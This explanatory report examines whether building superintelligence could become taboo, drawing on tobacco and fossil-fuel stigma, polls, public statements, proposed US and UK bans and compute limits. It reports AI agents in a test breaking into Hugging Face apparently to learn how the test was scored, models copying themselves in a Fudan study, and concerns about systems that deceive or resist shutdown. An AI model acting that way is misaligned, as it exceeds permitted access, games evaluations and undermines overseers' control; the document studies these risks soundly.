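By 2023, more than 1,600 institutions with about $40 trillion in total assets had made some commitment to divest from fossil fuels. Their fossil fuel shares were a small part of those assets.

### Green's case for condemning coal

In *Anti-Fossil Fuel Norms*, the political scientist Fergus Green explains why a campaign against fossil fuels might spread when a campaign against emissions had not. He applies the idea that norms spread best when they are clear and the chain from cause to injury is short. A coal mine is easier to picture than greenhouse gases, which are abstract and produced by billions of people. Coal also makes people living nearby ill, so a person can oppose a mine without accepting climate science. Campaigners can also name culprits, since 90 companies have produced nearly two-thirds of all past emissions.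 Green disclosed that he had previously worked as a consultant to a campaign against new coal mines.

The published version, *Anti-fossil fuel norms* (2018), points to national divestment decisions, moratoriums on new coal mines and bans on fracking as signs that these norms were emerging. It argues that the norms would also change what states want, by affecting both their sense of identity and their calculations. Green's article of the same name for IPPR, a British think tank, compares fossil fuels with slavery and nuclear testing. It also criticizes the usual advice to put a price on carbon, which economists have given since at least 1977 with limited political success. *COP26 and the dynamics of anti‐fossil fuel norms* (van Asselt and Green, 2023) describes the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow as an important change, because climate negotiations had largely not focused on fossil fuels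 until then.

A campaign against superintelligence would find some of Green's conditions easier to meet and others harder. Only a handful of companies could build it, so the culprits are easier to name than 90 energy companies. But "uncontrollable superintelligence" is even more abstract than greenhouse gases. Data centres are as easy to picture as coal mines, and people living near them may already object to their noise or electricity use. Targeting data centres would therefore attract more supporters, but it would also condemn much harmless work, as would a taboo on all very large models.

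Support for the campaign against fossil fuels has since weakened. In January 2025 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left an alliance of investors committed to cutting emissions, and the alliance then suspended its work. The big American banks left a similar alliance, which closed that October. BP raised its planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut its plans for low-carbon energy. The United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time in January 2026.

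Some of the pressure came from governments that penalized financial companies for shunning fossil fuels. Since 2021, Texas has restricted state investment in those it considers to be boycotting oil and gas. World coal use reached a record in 2024.

### What disgrace cost the two industries

Tobacco companies lost political access, while fossil fuel companies mostly kept theirs but seem to have lost more recruits. In 2023 the head of Abu Dhabi's national oil company presided over the UN climate conference. Enrolment in American petroleum engineering degrees fell by about three-quarters between 2014 and 2023, according to Lloyd Heinze of Texas Tech University, though a crash in oil prices in 2014 probably explains much of this.

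By the five tests, smoking in company has become shameful in many places, but selling cigarettes or fossil fuels is not taboo:

| Test | Selling cigarettes | Producing fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Actors do not seriously consider it | No, it is a legal business nearly everywhere | No, companies and governments plan new fields |
| Those who do it hide or deny it | They hid the health evidence, but they sell openly | They sell openly, though many advertise their cleaner projects |
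| The burden of proof is on those who want to go ahead | Yes, in health policy under Article 5.3 | For new coal mines in some countries; rarely for oil and gas |
| Third parties punish violators at a cost | A few have | Many investors pledged to, but the cost was low and some have withdrawn |
| Restraint holds when violation would pay | No | No, as BP's return to oil shows |

The clearest costly punishment came from CVS, an American pharmacy chain, which stopped selling tobacco in 2014 and gave up about $2 billion a year in sales. Even with overwhelming evidence that tobacco was harmful, 34 years passed between the surgeon general's report and the settlement, and another ten before the Article 5.3 guidelines. Many AI researchers expect superintelligence in much less time.

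### The money behind AI

AI would be harder to shun than either industry because so many people have a financial stake in it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put the share of the American stock market that depends on expectations about AI at roughly 40 percent, with a record one-third of the country's wealth in those shares. These categories are loose, since a company such as Microsoft would still have a business without AI. Even so, a university that dropped its oil shares in 2013 had to sell a few percent of its investments, while one that tried to drop everything connected with AI might have to sell two-fifths of its American shares. A fall in AI shares would also hurt savers who had never thought about AI.

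Axios calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI data centres. Investors in these data centres expect them to run more capable models, and local governments have come to rely on the taxes they bring in.

The leading developers have also begun to make money. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a possible $30 trillion market. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it is secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.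 Employees of several companies have also petitioned for a slower pace, while acknowledging that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

High pay would weaken any effect on recruitment. Karpf mentions entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000 a year, and offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to top engineers. Disgrace would have to be severe to outweigh such pay for most people, though a few exceptional researchers might matter more to an AI company than petroleum engineers do to an oil company.

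Karpf also objects to letting the industry design its own regulation, and predicts that AI companies will capture the outside evaluators who work inside them unless the government enforces the evaluators' role. This is close to the reasoning behind Article 5.3. But a health ministry can write a smoking ban without a tobacco company's help, while a government that wants to know whether a model resists being shut down needs access to the model and people who understand it. Most of these models and experts are at AI companies. Excluding AI developers from policy as thoroughly as tobacco companies are excluded would leave governments ill-informed, at least until they built up their own expertise.

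### A product that people like

Cigarettes lost standing over time because their harm showed in the people who bought them. Smokers fell ill, and many wished they could stop. Most AI users have no such experience. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and they presumably found it useful. Present systems cause some harm, but the main objection to superintelligence concerns systems that do not exist yet. Satisfied users have little reason to feel ashamed of today's models and may look forward to the next ones.

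Fossil fuels are a closer parallel than tobacco. Stigma has been hard to sustain because nearly every voter in a rich country buys fuel and values the heat and transport it provides, while the worst damage from burning it falls on others, mostly in the future. Campaigners responded by blaming producers rather than drivers. Opponents of superintelligence would have an even stronger reason to spare users, because telling hundreds of millions of people that it is disgraceful to ask an AI about homework or a medical problem would probably turn them against the campaign.

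Anti-tobacco campaigners could also expose a lie, because tobacco executives had denied a danger that their own scientists had found. Several heads of AI companies, by contrast, have said publicly that their technology might be catastrophic. This openness makes a scandal over hidden documents less likely, but it also gives critics an unusually simple charge, that these companies are building something they consider dangerous.

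### Condemning the project and sparing the product

A campaign could try to stigmatize a company's superintelligence project while leaving its ordinary products alone. Investors have made similar distinctions. Storebrand, a Scandinavian asset manager with $74 billion, began withdrawing from fossil fuels by selling its investments in coal companies. American chemical companies also made such a distinction when they turned against nerve gas.

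The association could give campaigners leverage. Ansar and colleagues note that a stigma on one small part of a large company can threaten sales of everything it makes. If hospitals and schools hesitated to buy software from a company with a notorious superintelligence project, and the project brought in little money, managers might well close it. The threat works only while the project is small and separate. A company whose future depended on the project would be more likely to fight, as the tobacco companies did.

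The way AI companies are organized makes it difficult to separate a dangerous project from the rest of the business. An energy company can sell a coal mine and keep its gas fields, but an AI company may have only a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each helping to pay for the next, with no separate project to close.

Companies could exploit this vagueness, as cigarette makers did with filters. In the early 1950s, when reports about cancer first hurt sales, the industry promoted filter cigarettes as a milder smoke. Their share of the market rose from less than 1 percent in 1952 to 73 percent in 1968, although *Consumer Reports* warned in 1958 that there was no evidence filters reduced the risk of cancer. If an AI company likewise sold its superintelligence as the controllable kind before anyone could check that claim, the stigma would help its sales. To prevent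 this, buyers and investors would have to treat any unverified system as uncontrollable.

So far, companies see little need to disown the goal of building superintelligence. In 2025 Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has raised billions of dollars for a company called Safe Superintelligence.

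## Public condemnation of building superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 critics of the race between AI companies asked for a six-month pause. By October 2025 many of the same people wanted a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organized both appeals. Most supporters of a prohibition still spoke of danger, and few said that building superintelligence was wrong in itself.

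### From a pause to a prohibition

The signatories of the 2023 letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* counts more than 33,700 signatories. No leading company paused, and within four months Musk had announced his own AI company. The signatories objected to the speed of development, so a laboratory could have paused for six months and then resumed without defying them.

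Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its organizers wanted to make it easier for experts to talk about the worst risks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could comfortably sign it, and did, because it did not blame anyone or call for a halt to AI development.

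Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further by calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 800 public figures had signed by its launch on 22 October 2025, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. The three company heads who had signed the May 2023 statement were not among these signatories.

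The public could also sign the statement, and the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives a total of 134,015 signatures. An earlier count on the statement's website was 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Neither number is good evidence of how strongly people feel, since signing is free and takes a minute.

Of the three appeals, only the 2025 statement condemns development, as a taboo on superintelligence would have to, but its condemnation is conditional. Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Like the scientific bodies' objection to heritable gene editing, the statement leaves room for development by a company that promises to do the safety work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would not have spoken out against a statement that simply said "never". He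 disliked the condition because he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone had shown superintelligence to be safe.

### Preachers, former ministers and hunger strikers

Religious leaders have come closest to calling the building of superintelligence sinful. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Walter Kim, also an evangelical leader, was more cautious and objected to racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters". Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI, also signed the call for a prohibition, and Transformer mentioned him in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The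 Vatican's doctrinal note on AI, from January 2025, warned that putting a human artefact in the place of God is idolatry, which condemns a way of treating AI more than the act of building it.

Former officials mostly compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Des Browne, British defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, does so at length in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He argues that today's AI scientists can offer no such reassurance, because they see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people. He adds that a bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.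 He wants Britain to ban superintelligence on its own soil and then recruit other countries.

The comparison conveys the scale of the danger but attaches little shame to building superintelligence. Browne belonged to the government that won parliament's approval in 2007 for replacing Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, so he presumably does not think that building a terrible weapon is always disgraceful. Beatrice Fihn, another signatory of the 2025 statement, has more experience with stigma. She led ICAN, which campaigned to stigmatize nuclear weapons and their defenders, when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

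Protesters have been willing to suffer for the cause, but there are few of them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Neither company changed course. Suffragettes also used hunger strikes, but they had a mass movement behind them. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

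Far more people object to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61 percent of Americans opposed new ones in their area in mid-2026, up from 49 percent that spring. Americans' expectations of AI and views on regulating it hardly changed over the same months. Opponents of local data centres may be unreliable allies for a campaign against superintelligence, since someone who objects to the noise may lose interest if the company builds elsewhere.

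### What the polls measure

The most quoted figure, 64 percent, comes from a survey that the communications firm Bryson Gillette carried out in autumn 2025, published in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It combines the 30 percent of adults who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34 percent who would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. In answer to a separate question, 64 percent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI.

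Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the result when he said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5 percent wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 16 percent wanted either that or development through normal business processes.

Other pollsters asked different questions in 2026. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, published its results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll about a proposed law. The later September figures come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), which covers a second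 Bryson Gillette survey.

| Date of poll | Sample (US) | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable |
| 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled? | 82% yes |
| 10–11 June 2026 | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards; 21% ban |
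| September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% yes |
| Published 30 Sept 2026 | Adults | What should AI companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes; 8% too slowly |
| End of Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |

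Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Two-thirds of voters backed one in the Data for Progress poll, but only a fifth did when the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as the other option. That choice was a little unfair to the ban, because it would have covered everything more powerful than today's systems, while the standards were meant to stop AI from evading human control. Still, most people seem to want the danger dealt with and don't insist on a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found Americans keen to slow development but not to stop it.

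A person can also support a ban without thinking badly of those it would restrain, just as most people want building codes without thinking badly of architects. None of the questions in the table was about whether building superintelligence is wrong.

The survey that comes closest to measuring moral condemnation directly was about AI in general. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 26.5 percent agreed that creating AI was wrong regardless of the benefits and 49.5 percent disagreed, while 35.6 percent thought it would be irresponsible not to create it. Only about a quarter saw creating AI as a matter of right and wrong. Respondents had just read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, so a question about superintelligence might have drawn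 much more disapproval. One hint of this is that 59.4 percent expected AI to cross boundaries that should never be crossed.

Moral objections to AI can be strong where they exist. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that aversion to AI is often moral and not just practical. According to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), people who scored one standard deviation higher on the study's scale of moralization used AI 42 percent less, even when it would have helped them. But the study covered art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, which are mostly products that campaigners against superintelligence would want to spare.

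In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Distrust makes stigma easier to create, but it is much weaker than disgrace. The public still sees people who misuse AI as a greater threat than those who build it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

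### The break-in at Hugging Face

Stigma sometimes grows after a shock, as fear of the hydrogen bomb grew after fallout turned up in milk. The best candidate for such a shock in AI so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that hundreds of agents had joined in, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to do damage.

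OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". That September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before there was another. By then members of Congress had proposed a ban, and some company leaders were asking for a slower pace. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on the poll in Labow's article, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote that loss of control, once science fiction, was becoming a more pressing concern. The break-in was not the only cause of these reactions, because AI was also becoming more capable very quickly.

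The break-in's effect on public opinion is hard to see. In September, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure had already risen to 55 percent by March, before the break-in, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

Fear for human survival may have grown. YouGov found that 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and 37 percent in 2025. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could "potentially threaten human survival". Some of the difference is probably due to wording, since that phrase is softer than "extinction". Support for slowing down was already high in 2023, when about 60 percent of Americans backed the six-month pause.

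The break-in also gave people little reason to be ashamed of building superintelligence. An accident strengthens a taboo against developing a technology only if people decide that nobody should have built it. In this case, nobody is reported to have been hurt, the agents were not superintelligent, and people could blame careless testing and conclude that OpenAI needed better security.

### Fantasy, fate or duty

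Some critics think superintelligence is a fantasy. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, known for their criticism of language models, warned against being distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers and took other people's data. They directed their moral criticism at the companies' present conduct. Their dismissal of the long-term danger has become harder to defend as AI has improved. It was also never a strong reason to let companies try to build superintelligence, since banning something impossible does little harm.

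A more common reply is that someone will build superintelligence anyway. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 67 percent of Americans expected this, including many who did not want it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a ban in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to a superintelligence plan announced by Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba.

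*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to question whether racing is always in a country's interest. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The model also includes the gap between the rivals, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about who will win.

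Suppose the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty. The formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

So a race is inevitable only if leaders think the harm from losing control would not be much greater than the benefit of winning. The model leaves out a lot, including how either state would check that the other had paused. The 15 percent is a guess based on surveys of researchers. In the model, public warnings can matter by making leaders expect more harm. But leaders who held back for that reason would be acting out of prudence and need not feel shame. Believing that a race is inevitable also makes shame less likely,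 because people rarely feel guilty about something they think would have happened without them.

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen turned the accusation against those who want to stop. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that deaths which AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Adler-Nissen calls this shaming of the accusers counter-stigmatization. Many Americans also see AI's potential to save lives as a reason to develop it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83 percent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 58 percent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But 66 percent thought the chance of such systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to.

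Signatories of the 2025 statement answer that the cures don't require superintelligence. Moore wants powerful tools that help cure diseases, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" for such benefits. The disagreement depends on how much medicine controllable AI can deliver, and how soon. If it delivers a lot, the duty to build superintelligence mostly disappears, but if it disappoints, the deaths of patients waiting for cures count against the taboo. In either case, a system that nobody can control would be an unreliable source of cures, so people who argue for building superintelligence to cure disease usually have to assume that it will be controllable.

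### A goal that companies still advertise

AI companies openly use the word "superintelligence", which they would avoid if building it were taboo. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". Microsoft set up a superintelligence team that November, a few weeks after the statement calling for a prohibition, and Meta had already put the word in the name of its main AI division. These companies have plainly considered building superintelligence and are not hiding it, so the first two of the five tests are not met.

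Some developers apparently feel that the word "superintelligence" needs a softening adjective, which is a small sign of discomfort. Microsoft says it wants "humanist superintelligence", and Ilya Sutskever's company is called Safe Superintelligence.

The burden of proof has shifted furthest, at least in public opinion. Large majorities want companies to show that they can control a system before they build it, and 86 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In practice, people who want to stop development still have to prove their case. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans, but companies are still allowed to train more powerful systems while the debate continues, so the third test is half met.

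Few outsiders have made sacrifices to punish anyone. People who moralize about AI do give up some of its benefits, but overall, AI use is growing. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37 to 51 percent, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Many people who distrust the leaders of AI companies evidently use those companies' products.

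Nobody has yet had the chance to build superintelligence and declined it, so there is no direct evidence on whether restraint would hold when developers could gain by abandoning it. The response to the 2023 letter is not encouraging, since the companies would not accept even a six-month pause.

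## Where a ban on superintelligence would draw the line

People can shame a company for building superintelligence only if they agree that it has done so. The nuclear taboo rarely raises this difficulty, because an explosion either is nuclear or isn't. Thomas Schelling similarly argued that two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other, but "some gas" leaves them guessing how much, where and against whom. An engineer who would refuse to build superintelligence also has to recognize when the work crosses the line, which is hard if each month's work looks much like the last.

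AI capabilities grow gradually, so there is no obvious boundary. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a typical engineer at Anthropic in mid-2026 produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80 percent of the company's code. That September, *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported disclosures from two leading laboratories that AI was doing more and more of the work on its next version. No particular day marks a company's change from having engineers who use AI to having AI that builds its own successor.

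Dual use makes the line even harder to draw. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that researchers in many sciences want AI to speed up their work, and AI research is one of those sciences. A model that can plan experiments for a chemist can probably plan them for the team training its successor. The chemical weapons treaty's test of purpose would not help, because people could build an uncontrollable system with good intentions.

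### The American bill

The most detailed attempt to write a ban into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 in the US Senate). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. At the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counted any system that matched or exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the bill as introduced, a system had to exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever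 its general intelligence.

The change matters because matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the earlier definition would have covered Astra.

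The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" it. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one such trait, including inside a company. The bill lists six. With those that Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes, they include the capacity to:

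- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Finally, the bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

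A person who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar describe as similar to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, takes this to mean that a court could order the company to dissolve, and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which relies on fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

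The bill probably contributes to stigma mainly through its nuclear comparison. A fine makes a violation a cost of doing business, while a prison term borrowed from nuclear law puts an AI developer in the same category as someone secretly building a bomb. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* picked up the comparison, reporting that Sanders wants superintelligence to be "as radioactive as enriched uranium".

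Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also wants governments to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". An earlier, more measured Senate bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, would have had the government test advanced systems, assess whether they might reach superintelligence or escape human control, and suggest a response to Congress. That approach avoids having to define in advance what is forbidden, but it also leaves the public without a forbidden act to condemn.

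### Britain's shorter version

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher argue for a new law in a short speech. Such bills seldom pass without the government's help.

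Three days later more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

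Support from several parties may help a norm more than an ambitious text, since the other party has a reason to defy a stigma that only one party backs. The American bill came from two leading progressives. Sobel's prohibition is also easier to remember than a list of six traits, but what it bans depends on how "artificial superintelligence" is defined.

### Counting operations

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, avoided this difficulty in their draft international agreement of November 2025. They would limit the amount of computation that goes into training a model, whatever the model turns out to be able to do:

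| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

To enforce these limits, governments would track the specialized chips that AI needs. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Leading models require thousands of chips, so a large project would be difficult to hide.

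Uranium enrichment is a useful precedent because it is also a matter of degree. Nuclear inspectors class uranium as "highly enriched" once the fissile isotope makes up 20 percent of it, and they pay special attention to anything above that level, although nothing dramatic happens at that point. A gradual process can therefore have a sharp legal boundary if everyone accepts the measure.

Computation is a worse measure for AI than enrichment is for uranium, though. Uranium at a given level of enrichment is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1960, but the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, so they chose a low limit that governments could change later. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the computation their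 limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times. The American bill's threshold for a pause is ten times their limit.

The draft agreement also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence by making training more efficient. This boundary is blurred too, because an efficient training method might help a hospital's model as much as a superintelligence project. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

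### Models that copy or improve themselves

The line could instead depend on what a system does. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. More than 200 public figures repeated the idea in September 2025, when they asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

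Self-replication is easy to picture, because people already fear things that spread by themselves, such as germs and computer viruses. A model starting a copy of itself on a stranger's computer is also a definite event. But the Beijing scientists objected to the ability to self-replicate, which a model may have without ever using. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models had started working copies of themselves, Meta's in half of trials and Alibaba's in nine-tenths. Both models were much weaker than the best systems of 2026. If the line is the ability to copy, AI had crossed it by the end of 2024, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

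Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has attracted more political attention. The blog Noahpinion, which published the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, described curbing the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate about pacing. In early November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI", then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone should be a priority for the new Congress and might win Republican votes.

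When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, which leaves much of the ban's scope unclear. A narrow version might forbid a laboratory to let AI design, train and test a successor without people making the important decisions, but companies could avoid it by keeping one person to approve the AI's decisions. A broad version would forbid any use of AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which companies may already be doing.

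### A speed limit

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a law with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects stopping development, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

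Under the speed limit, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

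In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver should stop. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half, which might be enough to notice a serious problem but perhaps not to solve it.

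Even a long waiting period does little to build a taboo. The company may do on day 15 what it could not do on day 14, so the rule treats AI-driven AI research as acceptable if done carefully. Similarly, people may disapprove of a driver who breaks a speed limit without thinking that driving is shameful.

### Would these rules cover a leading model?

Anthropic's best model of November 2026 is a good test case because METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had just estimated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

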